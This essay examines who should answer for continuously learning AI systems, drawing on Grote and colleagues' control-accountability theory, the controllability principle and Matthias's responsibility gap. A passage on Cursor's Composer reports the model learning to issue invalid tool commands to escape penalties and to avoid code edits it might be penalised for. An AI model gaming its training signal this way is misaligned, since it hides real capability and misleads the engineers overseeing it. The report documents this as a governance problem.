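# Who answers for AI systems that keep learning: developers or senior management

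## What accountability and control mean when an AI system keeps learning

Engineers usually train an AI model once on a large body of data, test it and release it, and it then stays the same until they replace it. The behaviour of a continuously learning system keeps changing after release, because the system learns from new data or from the way people use it. Companies have practical reasons to want such a system. Machines in manufacturing plants, for example, often generate too much data for a company to keep it all and retrain a model from the beginning each time. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies models that predict when machines will need maintenance, using five years of data on 25 product configurations from the German manufacturer Bosch. Methods that let a model go on learning lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with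 the alternatives.

These methods must address what researchers call forgetting, where a model that learns about new products can get worse at handling old ones. Suppose a supplier sells a factory a maintenance system of this kind. After learning from a new production line for several months, the system stops flagging a fault it used to catch, and a machine breaks and injures its operator. The system passed the tests that the supplier's engineers ran before release, but it had changed somewhat since then. Somebody has to answer for the injury, and deciding who requires knowing what answering for it involves and how much control anyone still had over the system.

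### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also applies well in other settings. *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, by Grote, Parker and Crowston, presents a theory of how companies should divide control and accountability for AI. It adopts Bovens's definition word for word and lists employers, peers, regulators, courts and society at large as possible forums.

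Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Bovens requires that sanctions be possible, though not that they be used, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", since an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress, and a forum may also approve of what it hears. A company that posts a safety report on its website is therefore transparent but not yet accountable to anyone, because no particular body can question it and act on the answers. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but it also affects how people act beforehand, because those who expect questions tend to prepare for them.

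In everyday speech the word runs together with three others, which the factory case helps to separate.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about the harm. The engineer who connected the new production line to the system helped to cause the injury, even if she did her job perfectly. Finding causes is part of holding someone to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists it alongside setting standards of conduct and building the capacity to impose sanctions. But even a complete list of causes would not settle who has to explain them.

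According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person contributed to the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. An engineer who noticed that fault warnings had stopped and did nothing can fairly be blamed, but one who had no means of noticing cannot. If nobody involved could have noticed, the result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

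Legal liability is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty. A court may order the supplier to compensate the injured operator without finding any engineer at fault, because some liability rules do not require fault. Bovens notes that most Western countries also accept that organisations themselves can be liable under civil, administrative and even criminal law.

Accountability, by contrast, obliges the supplier's head of engineering to appear before the safety regulator, explain how the company monitored the system after release, and accept the regulator's verdict, which may be favourable. Someone can be accountable without being to blame, and a forum often finds out who was blameless by questioning them.

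### Control over a system and control over people

Control also has a narrow meaning here. Grote and colleagues take it from psychology, where a person has control of a situation if she understands what is happening and can influence it in ways she can predict. Control over an AI system therefore means being able to understand, predict and influence what it does.

Management scholars also use "control" for the means by which a company gets its people to act in line with its goals, such as orders, targets and bonuses. A company can have complete managerial control without having control over the system. A chief executive can tell the engineers to repair the maintenance system by Friday, and they will put all other work aside to try, even though neither she nor they know why it stopped flagging the fault. Accountability is a form of managerial control. Bovens treats it as one of several ways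 to control people, since direct orders and financial incentives also influence conduct but don't require anyone to justify it.

A company can also have one part of control, influence over a system, without much of another, understanding of it. Google's image-recognition software once labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and the company reportedly responded by blocking the label, which showed influence but little sign of understanding. Grote and colleagues add that it remained unclear whether the developers could not find a fuller repair or had not put enough resources into looking for one. The difference matters greatly for assigning accountability, because control requires technical means, authority, time and staff, and a company can withhold most of these from engineers who could otherwise find the fault.

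### How a system learns after release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In a frozen system, neither the weights nor anything else that shapes behaviour changes until people deliberately retrain or replace the system. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), write $z_{s,t}$ for the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, which may include earlier messages, stored notes and the weights. The system draws its response to an input $x$ from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state stays at its release value, $z_{0,0}$, so the same question has the same distribution of answers on any day and for any user. In a learning system the state changes with experience, so two copies released at the same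 time can diverge because their users gave them different work.

The mildest form of such learning happens within a single conversation, where a chatbot's responses depend on what the user typed earlier. The effect disappears when the conversation ends, so developers at least have a known starting point to test from.

Stored memory lasts longer, because the system writes notes to an outside store and retrieves them in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much this can alter results. It tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, running each task four times. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule into memory. When one model, Mistral Large, learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times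 its rate without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate reached 2.6 times the rate without memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. With corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from about 25 to 40 per cent.

These gains probably overstate how well the method works, because the agents met the same tasks again, the feedback was always right, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. For accountability, the size of the gains matters less than the fact that the agents' behaviour changed a great deal while the weights stayed the same. The memory service is also designed for sharing, so a lesson from one user's session can reach every agent connected to the same store. In the experiments, no human vetted what went into the store.

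Periodic retraining changes a model's weights at times that people choose. Developers gather feedback from users, train a new version on it, test that version and release it. Each version stays fixed until the next release. The shorter the interval between releases, the closer this comes to continuous learning. Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrained an earlier model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach with Composer, the company's coding agent, whose new versions can appear several times a day. The engineers turn users' reactions into rewards, use them to adjust all the weights, and run a set of tests before each release.

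Composer's engineers could influence the model throughout, but they did not foresee two unwanted habits it developed. They had been discarding training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so it learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began avoiding risky edits to users' code by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The engineers noticed the second habit when their monitoring data showed a falling share of responses containing edits, and they changed the reward.

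In the fullest form of learning after release, a model's weights change during use and nobody decides on each update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, often for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although no one attacked it or chose the change. An operator can delete a bad note from a system's memory, but researchers have no reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from the weights. The operator can restore an older copy, but then loses everything useful the system has learned since. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, external sign-offs and red-team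 reviews, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, all refer to one specific set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in use once its weights change.

As of late 2026 these forms are at different stages. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that learning within a conversation and memory across conversations are already in wide use, while changes to the weights after release are still a subject of research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Since then, *CLaaS* (2026) has presented a system that collects an agent's live interactions and updates its weights from them. In November, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) was still comparing memory, weight updates and combinations of the two. Composer is somewhere in between,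 because it is a product in ordinary use but its weights are updated from its users' behaviour at short intervals, with a test before every change. A board member who asks today whether the company's system "learns" will therefore usually be asking about memory or retraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would not count memory as continual learning, since the weights do not change. The wider usage of Pacchiardi and colleagues is more useful for questions of accountability, because a system's behaviour can injure people whether or not its weights have changed.

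### The parties and what they decide

Users are the people who work with the system, such as the factory's maintenance planners. They decide whether to act on its output, whether to override it and whether to report that something looks wrong. How freely they can make these decisions depends on whether their employer gives them time to check the output and protects them when they don't follow it.

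Developers are the engineers and researchers who build and maintain the system. They choose the learning method, select data, design the tests and set technical limits on what the system may do. But Grote and colleagues mention developers who must answer for bias in a system even though they rely on training data from the internet that they cannot control. Senior management, the executives of the developer company, decides on release, budgets, staffing and deadlines, and so determines much of what the developers can do. The board of directors appoints and oversees those executives but rarely makes technical decisions. In Bovens's terms, the board is the forum to which the executives answer, and it is also an actor that shareholders, regulators and courts can question. Grote and colleagues argue that users and developers should be accountable according to how much control they have, and that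 accountability should pass to the developer company's senior management when developers cannot get enough control.

The boundary between developers and users is not always clear. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that the companies that build a model know things about it that others don't, while those that use it know the setting where it can do damage. A company that buys a model and trains it further also becomes a developer. If the system learns from use, even a maintenance planner who dismisses a warning may be supplying training data without meaning to change the system.

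Having so many contributors creates what Bovens and others call the problem of many hands, in which an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what to an outcome, or who should answer for it. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports, any one of which might have been harmless without the rest. The investigators, Leveson and Turner, found it hard to blame a single person. AI products add contributors from other companies. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, a model that Moonshot released for anyone to download. If Composer 2.5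 damaged a customer's code, the cause might lie in Moonshot's training, in Cursor's, or in the user reactions from which Cursor computed its rewards.

Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can proceed. It can hold the organisation to account rather than individuals. It can start with the person at the top, who answers to the outside world and then questions subordinates in turn. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only small bodies of equals, such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. He considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but it also requires the most evidence. In the factory case, the forum would need to know what the system had learned, from whose data, and which of the supplier's staff could have seen it happening.

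## A rule for deciding who answers: users, developers or senior management

Before any accident happens, a company needs to decide who should be ready to answer for its system. Grote and colleagues, whose theory appeared in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026, propose the rule that accountability should follow control. This rule depends on a claim about how harm occurs.

### Why separating control from accountability raises risk

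In the theory, control lets people prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so. An engineer can protect a machine's operator if she notices that the maintenance system has stopped flagging a fault and can restore an older version. If she also expects somebody to ask what she did, she has a reason to act even when leaving the system running would be cheaper.

Risk rises when one person controls a system and another is accountable for it. The accountable person wants to prevent harm but cannot, and the person in control may follow their own interests because they never have to answer for the harm. Grote and colleagues add that people with control can create this situation by passing accountability to people without it. For example, an executive might set a release date that leaves no time for testing, then have the engineers sign a statement that the system is safe.

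Grote had developed much of this argument before the current generation of AI. In *Designing Controllable Accountabilities of Future Internet of Things Applications*, Boos and Grote (2012) considered everyday objects fitted with chips and sensors, such as radio tags that let a company check whether a product is genuine. Because this technology can record who did what and when, workers may have to answer for things that nobody could previously trace to them, without gaining more influence over those things. Boos and Grote wanted designers to go through a planned work process person by person and compare what each would have to answer for with what each would control. Where the two did not match, the designers could change the technology or the work before putting either into practice.

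They already defined control much as the 2026 theory does, and they counted tools, resources, time and decision authority as part of influence. They also divided accountability into visibility (explaining one's work so that others can understand it), responsibility (the duties of a role) and liability (under laws and contracts). A person can have enough control for one of these but too little for another. For example, a warehouse worker can easily report that a tag failed to scan but cannot guarantee that the product is genuine.

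Boos and Grote also drew on Grote's 2009 proposal to stop holding operators of automated systems accountable for things they could not control, and to hold the designers and the organisations that run the systems more accountable. She expected this to force designers and organisations to make the systems easier to control. The 2026 theory applies the same mechanism one level higher in the company, because the designers of a learning system may lose control of it too.

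### Three levels of adaptivity

Grote and colleagues sort AI systems by their "autonomous adaptivity", roughly how far a system works and changes without anyone directing it. A programmed system, or a model with few weights, has low adaptivity. A model with many weights has medium adaptivity if its developers have frozen it. A deep neural network, a large model built from many layers of simple calculations, has high adaptivity if it keeps learning from new data.

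At each level, the theory separates a system's functioning, meaning whether it works correctly, from the outcomes of using it, such as a faulty diagnosis or an unfair hiring decision. The table below summarizes the allocation Grote and colleagues propose. An operating envelope is a set of limits on a system's tasks, training data, inputs and outputs.

| | Low adaptivity | Medium adaptivity | High adaptivity |
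|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls outcomes | Users, if the system is explainable and leaves the final decision to them | Users in part at best; developers in part, by setting and maintaining limits on use | Developers in part, by intense testing and monitoring within an operating envelope; users not at all |
| Who answers for outcomes | Users, if they have the conditions for control | Developers, if they have the conditions for control | Developers, if they have the conditions for partial control |
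| Who controls functioning | Developers, if they can choose the learning techniques | Developers, if they can choose the learning techniques | Developers in part, by intense testing and monitoring within an operating envelope |
| Who answers for functioning | Developers, if they have the conditions for control | Developers, if they have the conditions for control | Developers, if the conditions for their control can be established; otherwise their senior management |
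| Who answers for organisational support | Senior management of both companies, for strengthening the agency of users and developers | Users' senior management, for preventing misuse of the control users still have; developers' senior management, for strengthening developers' agency | Senior management of both companies, for monitoring and feedback systems |

Users can answer for outcomes at the low level only if the developers and the users' employer meet certain conditions. The developers must have made the system explainable, so that users know what data it learned from or how it weighs different factors. The employer must give users time to add their own judgement and must not punish them for overriding a recommendation. Developers therefore answer, in part, for whether they gave users the technical means of control.

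At the medium level, the model is too complicated for users to follow, and accountability for outcomes moves to developers. They do not make the individual decisions, but they can decide where and how the system may operate. Grote and colleagues cite Jain's research on teams in a competition to build conversational software for Amazon's Alexa. The teams knew that the aim was engaging conversation, and most kept it within socially acceptable limits by relying on heavily scripted rules rather than large language models. Grote and colleagues take this as a sign that developers who feel accountable for outcomes will choose techniques they can control. The teams may also have chosen scripts because scripts are easier to build and test.

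Under the clause in the last column, which matters most for a continuously learning system, developers answer for how the system functions if the conditions for their control can be established. Otherwise, their senior management does. Grote and colleagues have in mind executives who want to push the limits of what is possible to get ahead of competitors, without adequate safeguards for testing and monitoring. They mention a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, days after the launch of its model GPT-4o. They expect executives who have to answer for such a system to set up sound procedures for reducing risk and build closer ties with independent oversight bodies. They also expect these executives to be more willing to look for anomalies before they cause harm and to listen to experts anywhere in the company.

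Senior management is accountable for something at every level, as the bottom row shows. Even when the engineers are accountable for a frozen model, senior managers must be able to explain what authority and support they gave the engineers.

The scale combines a model's complexity with its capacity to learn after release, which makes some systems hard to place in one of its three levels. A simple scoring formula can have few weights yet adjust them every night. An agent whose weights are fixed may still behave differently each week because of what it has stored in memory. In such cases it makes sense to ask directly how well people can understand, predict and influence the system, since the levels are only a rough guide to that.

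### A lender's credit scores in three versions

Suppose a software company supplies a credit-scoring system to a lender. The lender's loan officers are the users, and the supplier's engineers are the developers. The lender refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

In the simplest version, the system adds up points for a dozen facts, such as income and missed payments. The loan officer can see the points, notice that one of the debts belongs to another person with the same name, and approve the loan anyway. She answers for the refusal if she had time to check and the lender doesn't penalise officers for overriding the score. The engineers answer for whether the system adds the points correctly and displays them clearly. If the lender cuts officers' bonuses for overriding scores, the officer lacks one of the conditions for control, and the lender's executives have to explain the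 policy.

The supplier then replaces the points with a neural network, which it trains on millions of past loans and freezes. The officer sees a score and a short list of reasons, but she cannot check how the network arrived at them. The engineers now answer for the refusal as well as the software. They could have limited the network to applicants who resemble the people in its training data and sent everyone else to a loan officer. If they knew the data included few self-employed people and let the network score such applicants anyway, they have to justify that choice. The lender's executives must stop officers from abusing the control they still have, for instance by re-entering a friend's details in different ways until the score is high enough.

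In the third version, the network keeps learning from repayments. A factory closes, many borrowers in the town fall behind, and the network lowers its scores for everyone there. New employers arrive a year later, but by then the lender is making so few loans in the town that the network receives almost no evidence that people there can repay, and its scores stay low. If the engineers had a record of every update, a test that compared scores between towns, enough staff to run it and the authority to stop the learning, they answer for failing to catch the problem. But if they had asked for the test and the supplier's executives had refused because it would have delayed the release by a month, the engineers lacked the conditions for control, and the executives answer for the network's functioning.

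### Who answers for the refused loans

It is less clear who answers for the refusals themselves. Grote and colleagues transfer only accountability for functioning to senior management in their table. They name developers as accountable for the outcomes of a continuously learning system when the developers have the conditions for partial control, and name nobody when developers lack those conditions. In the text, however, they write that accountability for "functioning and outcomes rests with senior management" when executives push developers to the edge of their capabilities.

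The difference would matter a great deal to the people who were refused loans. If the executives answer only for how the network functions, a regulator can ask them why the engineers had no test, and they can reply that the network did what its designers intended, which was to learn from repayments. This leaves a responsibility gap, because the regulator would have nobody to question about the creditworthy people the lender turned away. The loan officers had no control over the scores, and the engineers lacked the conditions for control. Under the broader wording, the executives must also explain the refusals. That wording fits the theory better, because executives who never have to answer for outcomes have less reason to prevent bad ones.

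The table also has a smaller inconsistency. Developers answer for outcomes if the conditions for their control "have been established", but they answer for the functioning of a continuously learning system if those conditions "can be established". Read literally, the second phrase would leave the engineers accountable even though their executives had refused the test, because the executives could have allowed it. Grote and colleagues almost certainly don't intend this, since they want to stop people in control from passing accountability to people who lack control.

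In their discussion, they describe the transfer a third way: senior managers may have to answer when developers cannot understand a system and also lack the encouragement and means to create other safeguards, or even to voice concerns. Under this narrower test, executives who had paid for every safeguard the engineers could think of might not have to answer, and then nobody would answer for a network that was still beyond anyone's control. Under the table's simple "otherwise", those executives would remain accountable, although they might object that they had no more control than the engineers.

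A company that adopts the rule therefore has to decide how to word it. The wording that best fits the reasoning behind it makes developers answerable for a continuously learning system's functioning and outcomes if the conditions for their control are in place, and makes their senior management answerable for both if they are not.

### What the six propositions cover

Grote and colleagues summarise their theory in six propositions. The most basic is that risks fall to the extent that control and accountability are aligned. They expect alignment to be more likely when the parties consider a system's adaptivity early on, along with the problems it creates for control and accountability, when they govern the system together instead of leaving the rules to one central company, and when they negotiate for joint gains. Without such negotiation, each party may try to get as much control and as little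 accountability as it can. They expect parties to be more likely to negotiate for joint gains when they share information extensively, helped by an effort to see matters from the other side, and when they share a norm of accountability. They think this norm can help even when one party is much more powerful than the others.

In their public health example, researchers developing a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool consulted extensively with a health agency, and the two sides settled on a model that everyone could understand, although a far more complex one would have been slightly more accurate. Their other examples are less encouraging. After several severe accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, the US road-safety regulator struggled to find out exactly how the system worked.

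Joint governance is also hard to reconcile with a rule for deciding who answers. Grote and colleagues want the parties to share control of, and accountability for, every decision made during a system's life. But Bovens thought that making every member answerable for the whole suited only small bodies of equals, and a lender, its loan officers and its supplier are not equals. Even if they shared decisions about a system, they would still have to state clearly who answers for what.

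Grote and colleagues offer a theory and leave the testing to later research. For simplicity, they assume that one company develops a system and another uses it, so they do not consider start-ups, freelancers or consumers in any detail. They also set aside market pressure and legal requirements. Senior management does not appear in any of their six propositions, so researchers could confirm all six without comparing companies that transfer accountability to executives with companies that leave it with engineers. For now, the case for the transfer depends on the general claim that control and accountability belong together, and there is a good deal of evidence about that claim from other kinds of work.

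### Should people answer only for what they control?

Accountants call this idea the controllability principle. Fischer (2010), in *The Application of the Controllability Principle and Managers' Responses*, defines it as the view that managers should be held accountable only for what they can control. He follows historians who trace it to the American railroads, whose head offices had to direct people working far away. Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, remarked in 1885 that a manager answerable for results needed "pretty full power" over the railroad property he worked with. In 1965 the accounting scholar David Solomons recommended that companies ignore matters outside a division's control when appraising its managers.

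The principle seems fair to managers, should make their appraisals more reliable, and gives them less reason to distort their behaviour to protect themselves. But Fischer cites a series of studies which found that companies rarely apply it. Some deliberately include factors managers can't control in appraisals. Others have little choice, because in a complicated business nobody can separate what a manager controlled from what she didn't.

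Robert Simons of Harvard Business School found the same pattern on a larger scale. His paper *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation* (2010) uses 102 field studies to compare managers' span of control (the resources they command) with their span of accountability (the range of results on which the company judges them). The two matched closely in only a small number of tasks and functions, where the work exploits what a company already does well. In most situations accountability was wider than control. Simons calls the difference the "Entrepreneurial Gap" and suggests that executives create it because they want people to innovate.

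According to *Broader Reach, More Innovation*, strategy+business' summary of the research, 70 per cent of the organisations asked managers to meet targets that went beyond the resources they controlled. One was an investment bank that had judged its group heads on narrow measures of transaction volume. When its senior executives wanted more innovation, they made the group heads answer for bringing in their own business, allocating resources and cutting costs to increase profit. Executives at a technology start-up, by contrast, wanted lower costs and tighter operations, so they replaced company-wide goals, such as growth in market share, with narrow roles and clear performance standards.

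*How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (Simons and Dávila, 2021) gives a more detailed case, following the German company Henkel from 2008 to 2013 as it carried out a new strategy. Henkel's senior managers deliberately made accountability wider than control to encourage initiative and better performance. By the end of the period, Henkel was a top performer in its markets and led the index of Germany's largest listed companies in stock returns. One company's success cannot show how much this gap contributed, especially since Henkel was also changing its strategy, structure and culture. But it shows that a large company can deliberately depart from the controllability principle and prosper.

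This evidence weakens the idea that people must never answer for more than they control, but it weakens the rule for AI systems less. Simons studied how companies judge performance, where a manager who misses a target may lose a bonus. Accountability in the sense used for AI systems begins with an obligation to explain. A regulator can reasonably ask the supplier's engineers what they knew about the falling credit scores, even if they could not have prevented the fall, and impose consequences only for what they could control.

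A result that someone doesn't control can also be evidence of how well they did their job. Fischer describes how the accounting theorists Antle and Demski refined the controllability principle by concentrating on the information in a performance measure. For instance, the engineers cannot control how many refused applicants complain. But if complaints from one town triple and nobody at the supplier looks into them, the number is good evidence of how diligent the engineers were, or of how much time and staff their executives allowed them.

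Ordinary practice also gives some support to moving accountability upwards. Hofmann and Indjejikian (2018), in *Authority and Accountability in Hierarchies*, cite evidence that companies evaluate senior managers on broad financial measures, which combine many people's results, and people at lower ranks on narrower ones. Executives already answer for profits that depend on exchange rates and competitors, so answering for the results of a system they did not build and cannot fully explain would be familiar.

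### How people respond when accountability exceeds control

Employees have mixed reactions to answering for more than they control. Fischer notes that case studies have reported discomfort and tension among such managers, but that some managers find a lack of control a positive challenge. *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance* (2011) reports a survey of 440 managers. Where companies disregarded the principle, managers were less sure what their role required, and this uncertainty was associated with poorer performance. Disregarding the principle affected performance only through managers' perceptions of their roles. The effect on performance was not significant among top-level managers, who seemed to cope better with factors they could not control.

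The finding about top managers only partly supports a rule that passes accountability to them. It suggests that executives can bear wide accountability without doing their jobs worse, but a survey of this kind cannot show whether they would make a learning system safer.

Greater autonomy can protect people from the stress of being accountable, according to 2006 research by Hall, Royle and others that Grote and colleagues cite. Resources appear to matter in a similar way. In *Accountability for others, perceived resources, and well being*, Zellars, Hochwarter and colleagues (2011) studied people who had to answer for the work of others, in samples of 201 and 182. Job satisfaction fell steadily as this accountability increased among those who felt short of resources, but the relationship was not linear among those who felt well supplied. The leader of an engineering team is in much the same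 position, since she has to answer for her colleagues' work on a system and depends on executives for the staff and time to supervise it.

Accountability affects judgement as well as wellbeing. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviews the research on how accountable people feel, including an influential 1999 survey by Lerner and Tetlock. Lerner and Tetlock found that people usually think harder and judge better if they know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. They anticipate objections because they don't want to look foolish. If they already know what the audience wants, they tend to choose whatever will be easiest to defend. If they learn only afterwards that they must answer for a decision, they look for justifications and excuses.

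In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The ones that help require an audience that people respect and no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Grote and colleagues also conclude from the 1999 survey that accountability reduces a bias in people's decisions only if they understand the bias and its effects. An engineer who doesn't know that a network can cut off its own supply of evidence about a town will not discover it just because she expects hard questions.

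When a company's system keeps learning, the timing of the decision about who answers for it is particularly important. If the supplier names the people who will answer for the credit scores before release, they have reason to look for weaknesses when an independent reviewer later questions them, while the problems can still be corrected. An engineer whom executives choose to answer for the refusals after a newspaper has reported them has strong reason to defend what she did.

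Some companies try to be fair by asking people to account for how they made a decision, not how it turned out. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three experiments in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Accountability for the process led to better judgement than accountability for the outcome when the task was fairly simple, but not when it was complex, with the meaning of one piece of information depending on the others. Diagnosing a learning network is probably closer to the complex tasks. A supplier that asks its engineers only whether they followed the testing procedure may therefore be treating them fairly without improving the scores.

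Direct evidence about AI developers is much thinner, and Grote and colleagues describe research on technology developers' working conditions as scarce. They cite work by Hagtvedt and others on developers who used informal, highly personal strategies to limit what new AI systems could do, so that human users would stay involved. They also cite a study by Myers of developers who took workers' concerns into account even when this went against the interests of the workers' managers. These developers built a system for reporting operational problems so that workers could also use it to raise issues they wanted solved. So at least some developers feel answerable for what their systems do to other people, beyond what their instructions require. Such studies cannot establish how common this attitude is, or whether developers keep it under tight deadlines.

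### When outsiders bear the harm

The theory allows for some gap between accountability and control. Developers of a continuously learning system have only partial control, but Grote and colleagues hold them accountable if the conditions for that partial control exist. They expect these developers to use their remaining influence to make up for the control they lack, for example by limiting the situations in which the system may operate. Henkel's executives hoped for something similar when they gave managers wider targets than resources. The question is how large a gap a company may create when outsiders could get hurt.

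One difference from Simons's cases is who is harmed when initiative fails. If a group head at the investment bank misses her profit target, she may lose her bonus and the bank's owners may earn less, but they agreed to the arrangement and stand to gain when it works. The people who cannot get loans never agreed to bear the risk, and they gain nothing from the engineers' extra initiative. Grote and colleagues consider the interests of people affected by AI decisions only indirectly, assuming that aligning control with accountability will also protect them.

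Another difference is how much initiative can achieve. A manager with too few resources can often persuade colleagues to help, find new customers or cut costs elsewhere. An engineer who needs a test that compares scores between towns can perhaps build it in her spare time, and some pressure might encourage her to. But she can't predict how a network will change, however hard she works, if nobody yet knows how. Pressure may then do harm, because it gives her a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend and to play down doubts she can't resolve.

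There is a reasonable argument for holding engineers accountable for somewhat more than they fully control. If incomplete control excused them, they would have little reason to extend it, and some might prefer not to learn what their system was doing. It is also hard to see how anyone could build a continuously learning system under a strict controllability principle, since no developer controls such a system completely.

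A gap therefore seems tolerable where developers can close it themselves, or can safely stop the system if they fail. The supplier's engineers could fairly answer for low scores they did not foresee if they were free to suspend the learning as soon as they had doubts, because they can do that without understanding what the network has learned. If the executives insist that the network keep learning while the engineers look for an explanation, the executives should answer for the loans the lender refuses in the meantime.

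## Whether managers can fairly answer for what nobody could predict

If a regulator asks the supplier's executives to explain the refused loans, they can reply that they understand the network less than their engineers do. The rule that accountability follows control seems to support them, because if it excuses engineers who cannot predict what a system will do, it should also excuse executives who cannot read its code. Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since 2004, when Andreas Matthias claimed in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

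### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with machines that don't learn. An operating manual describes what a device will do, which gives the operator control over it and therefore responsibility for the results. Even a candle has a kind of unwritten manual. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because explosions are not part of normal use. Some accidents are nobody's fault, and society bears the loss. An example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

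Systems that keep learning upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Because the system learns by trial and error, its makers have to allow some errors.

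His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, its makers and operators cannot predict its behaviour well enough to have that control.
3. Nobody else has that control either.
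4. Therefore, when behaviour that the machine has learned causes harm, it can be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias hardly defends the claim that nobody else has control. He discusses programmers, manufacturers and operators but not senior managers, and the only executive in his paper is a passenger in the lift example. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. That point matters most for senior managers because they decide whether to sell the system.

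He also doubts that the manufacturer could have sold a safer system, because he expected that useful machines would need to learn while operating. Most AI products today do useful work with weights that stay fixed between releases, so a company that lets a system learn continuously has usually chosen to do so.

The premise that responsibility requires control is most convincing when responsibility means blame. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, accept that people are blameworthy only for things within their control, but they argue that accountability requires less. If a man slaps you during a conversation, you can demand an explanation even if it turns out he had a seizure, because you need only a reasonable suspicion that he was in control. A regulator can likewise question the executives first, but it can fairly blame or penalise them only for something they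 controlled or agreed to answer for.

### Responsibility for the release

A driver who is too drunk to steer cannot control her car, but she is still to blame for a crash because she could have stopped drinking. Philosophers call it tracing when responsibility for an event is based on an earlier choice like this. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) use this idea to argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm was an accident and nobody deserves blame, or somebody is indirectly to blame for it. They reject Matthias's first premise because control over an earlier choice can be enough. In an earlier paper, *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023), they list designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as candidates for indirect blame. They don't mention executives separately, although executives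 often have the most control over the earlier choice, since they decide on release and budgets.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) apply this reasoning to managers in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the manager of a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads if she knew that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider it more controversial to say the same of the developers, who have less power over such decisions. This answers the executives' excuse, because they controlled the release and don't need to understand the weights to be responsible for it.

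Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2018 case in which an Uber test car driving in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who had failed to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber also bore some culpability, because it had chosen to test features on a public road before they were safe, and that it therefore owed the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

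Tracing works only if the person who made the earlier choice knew enough at the time. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out a related requirement for designing systems. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain it, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using a system must know enough about its abilities and limits, recognise that others can hold her responsible for it, and be able to act accordingly. Companies easily divide these qualities between people. The supplier's engineers may know that the network could treat towns differently, while the executives have the authority to delay its release. The company can close this gap by making sure the engineers' warnings reach the executives before they decide.

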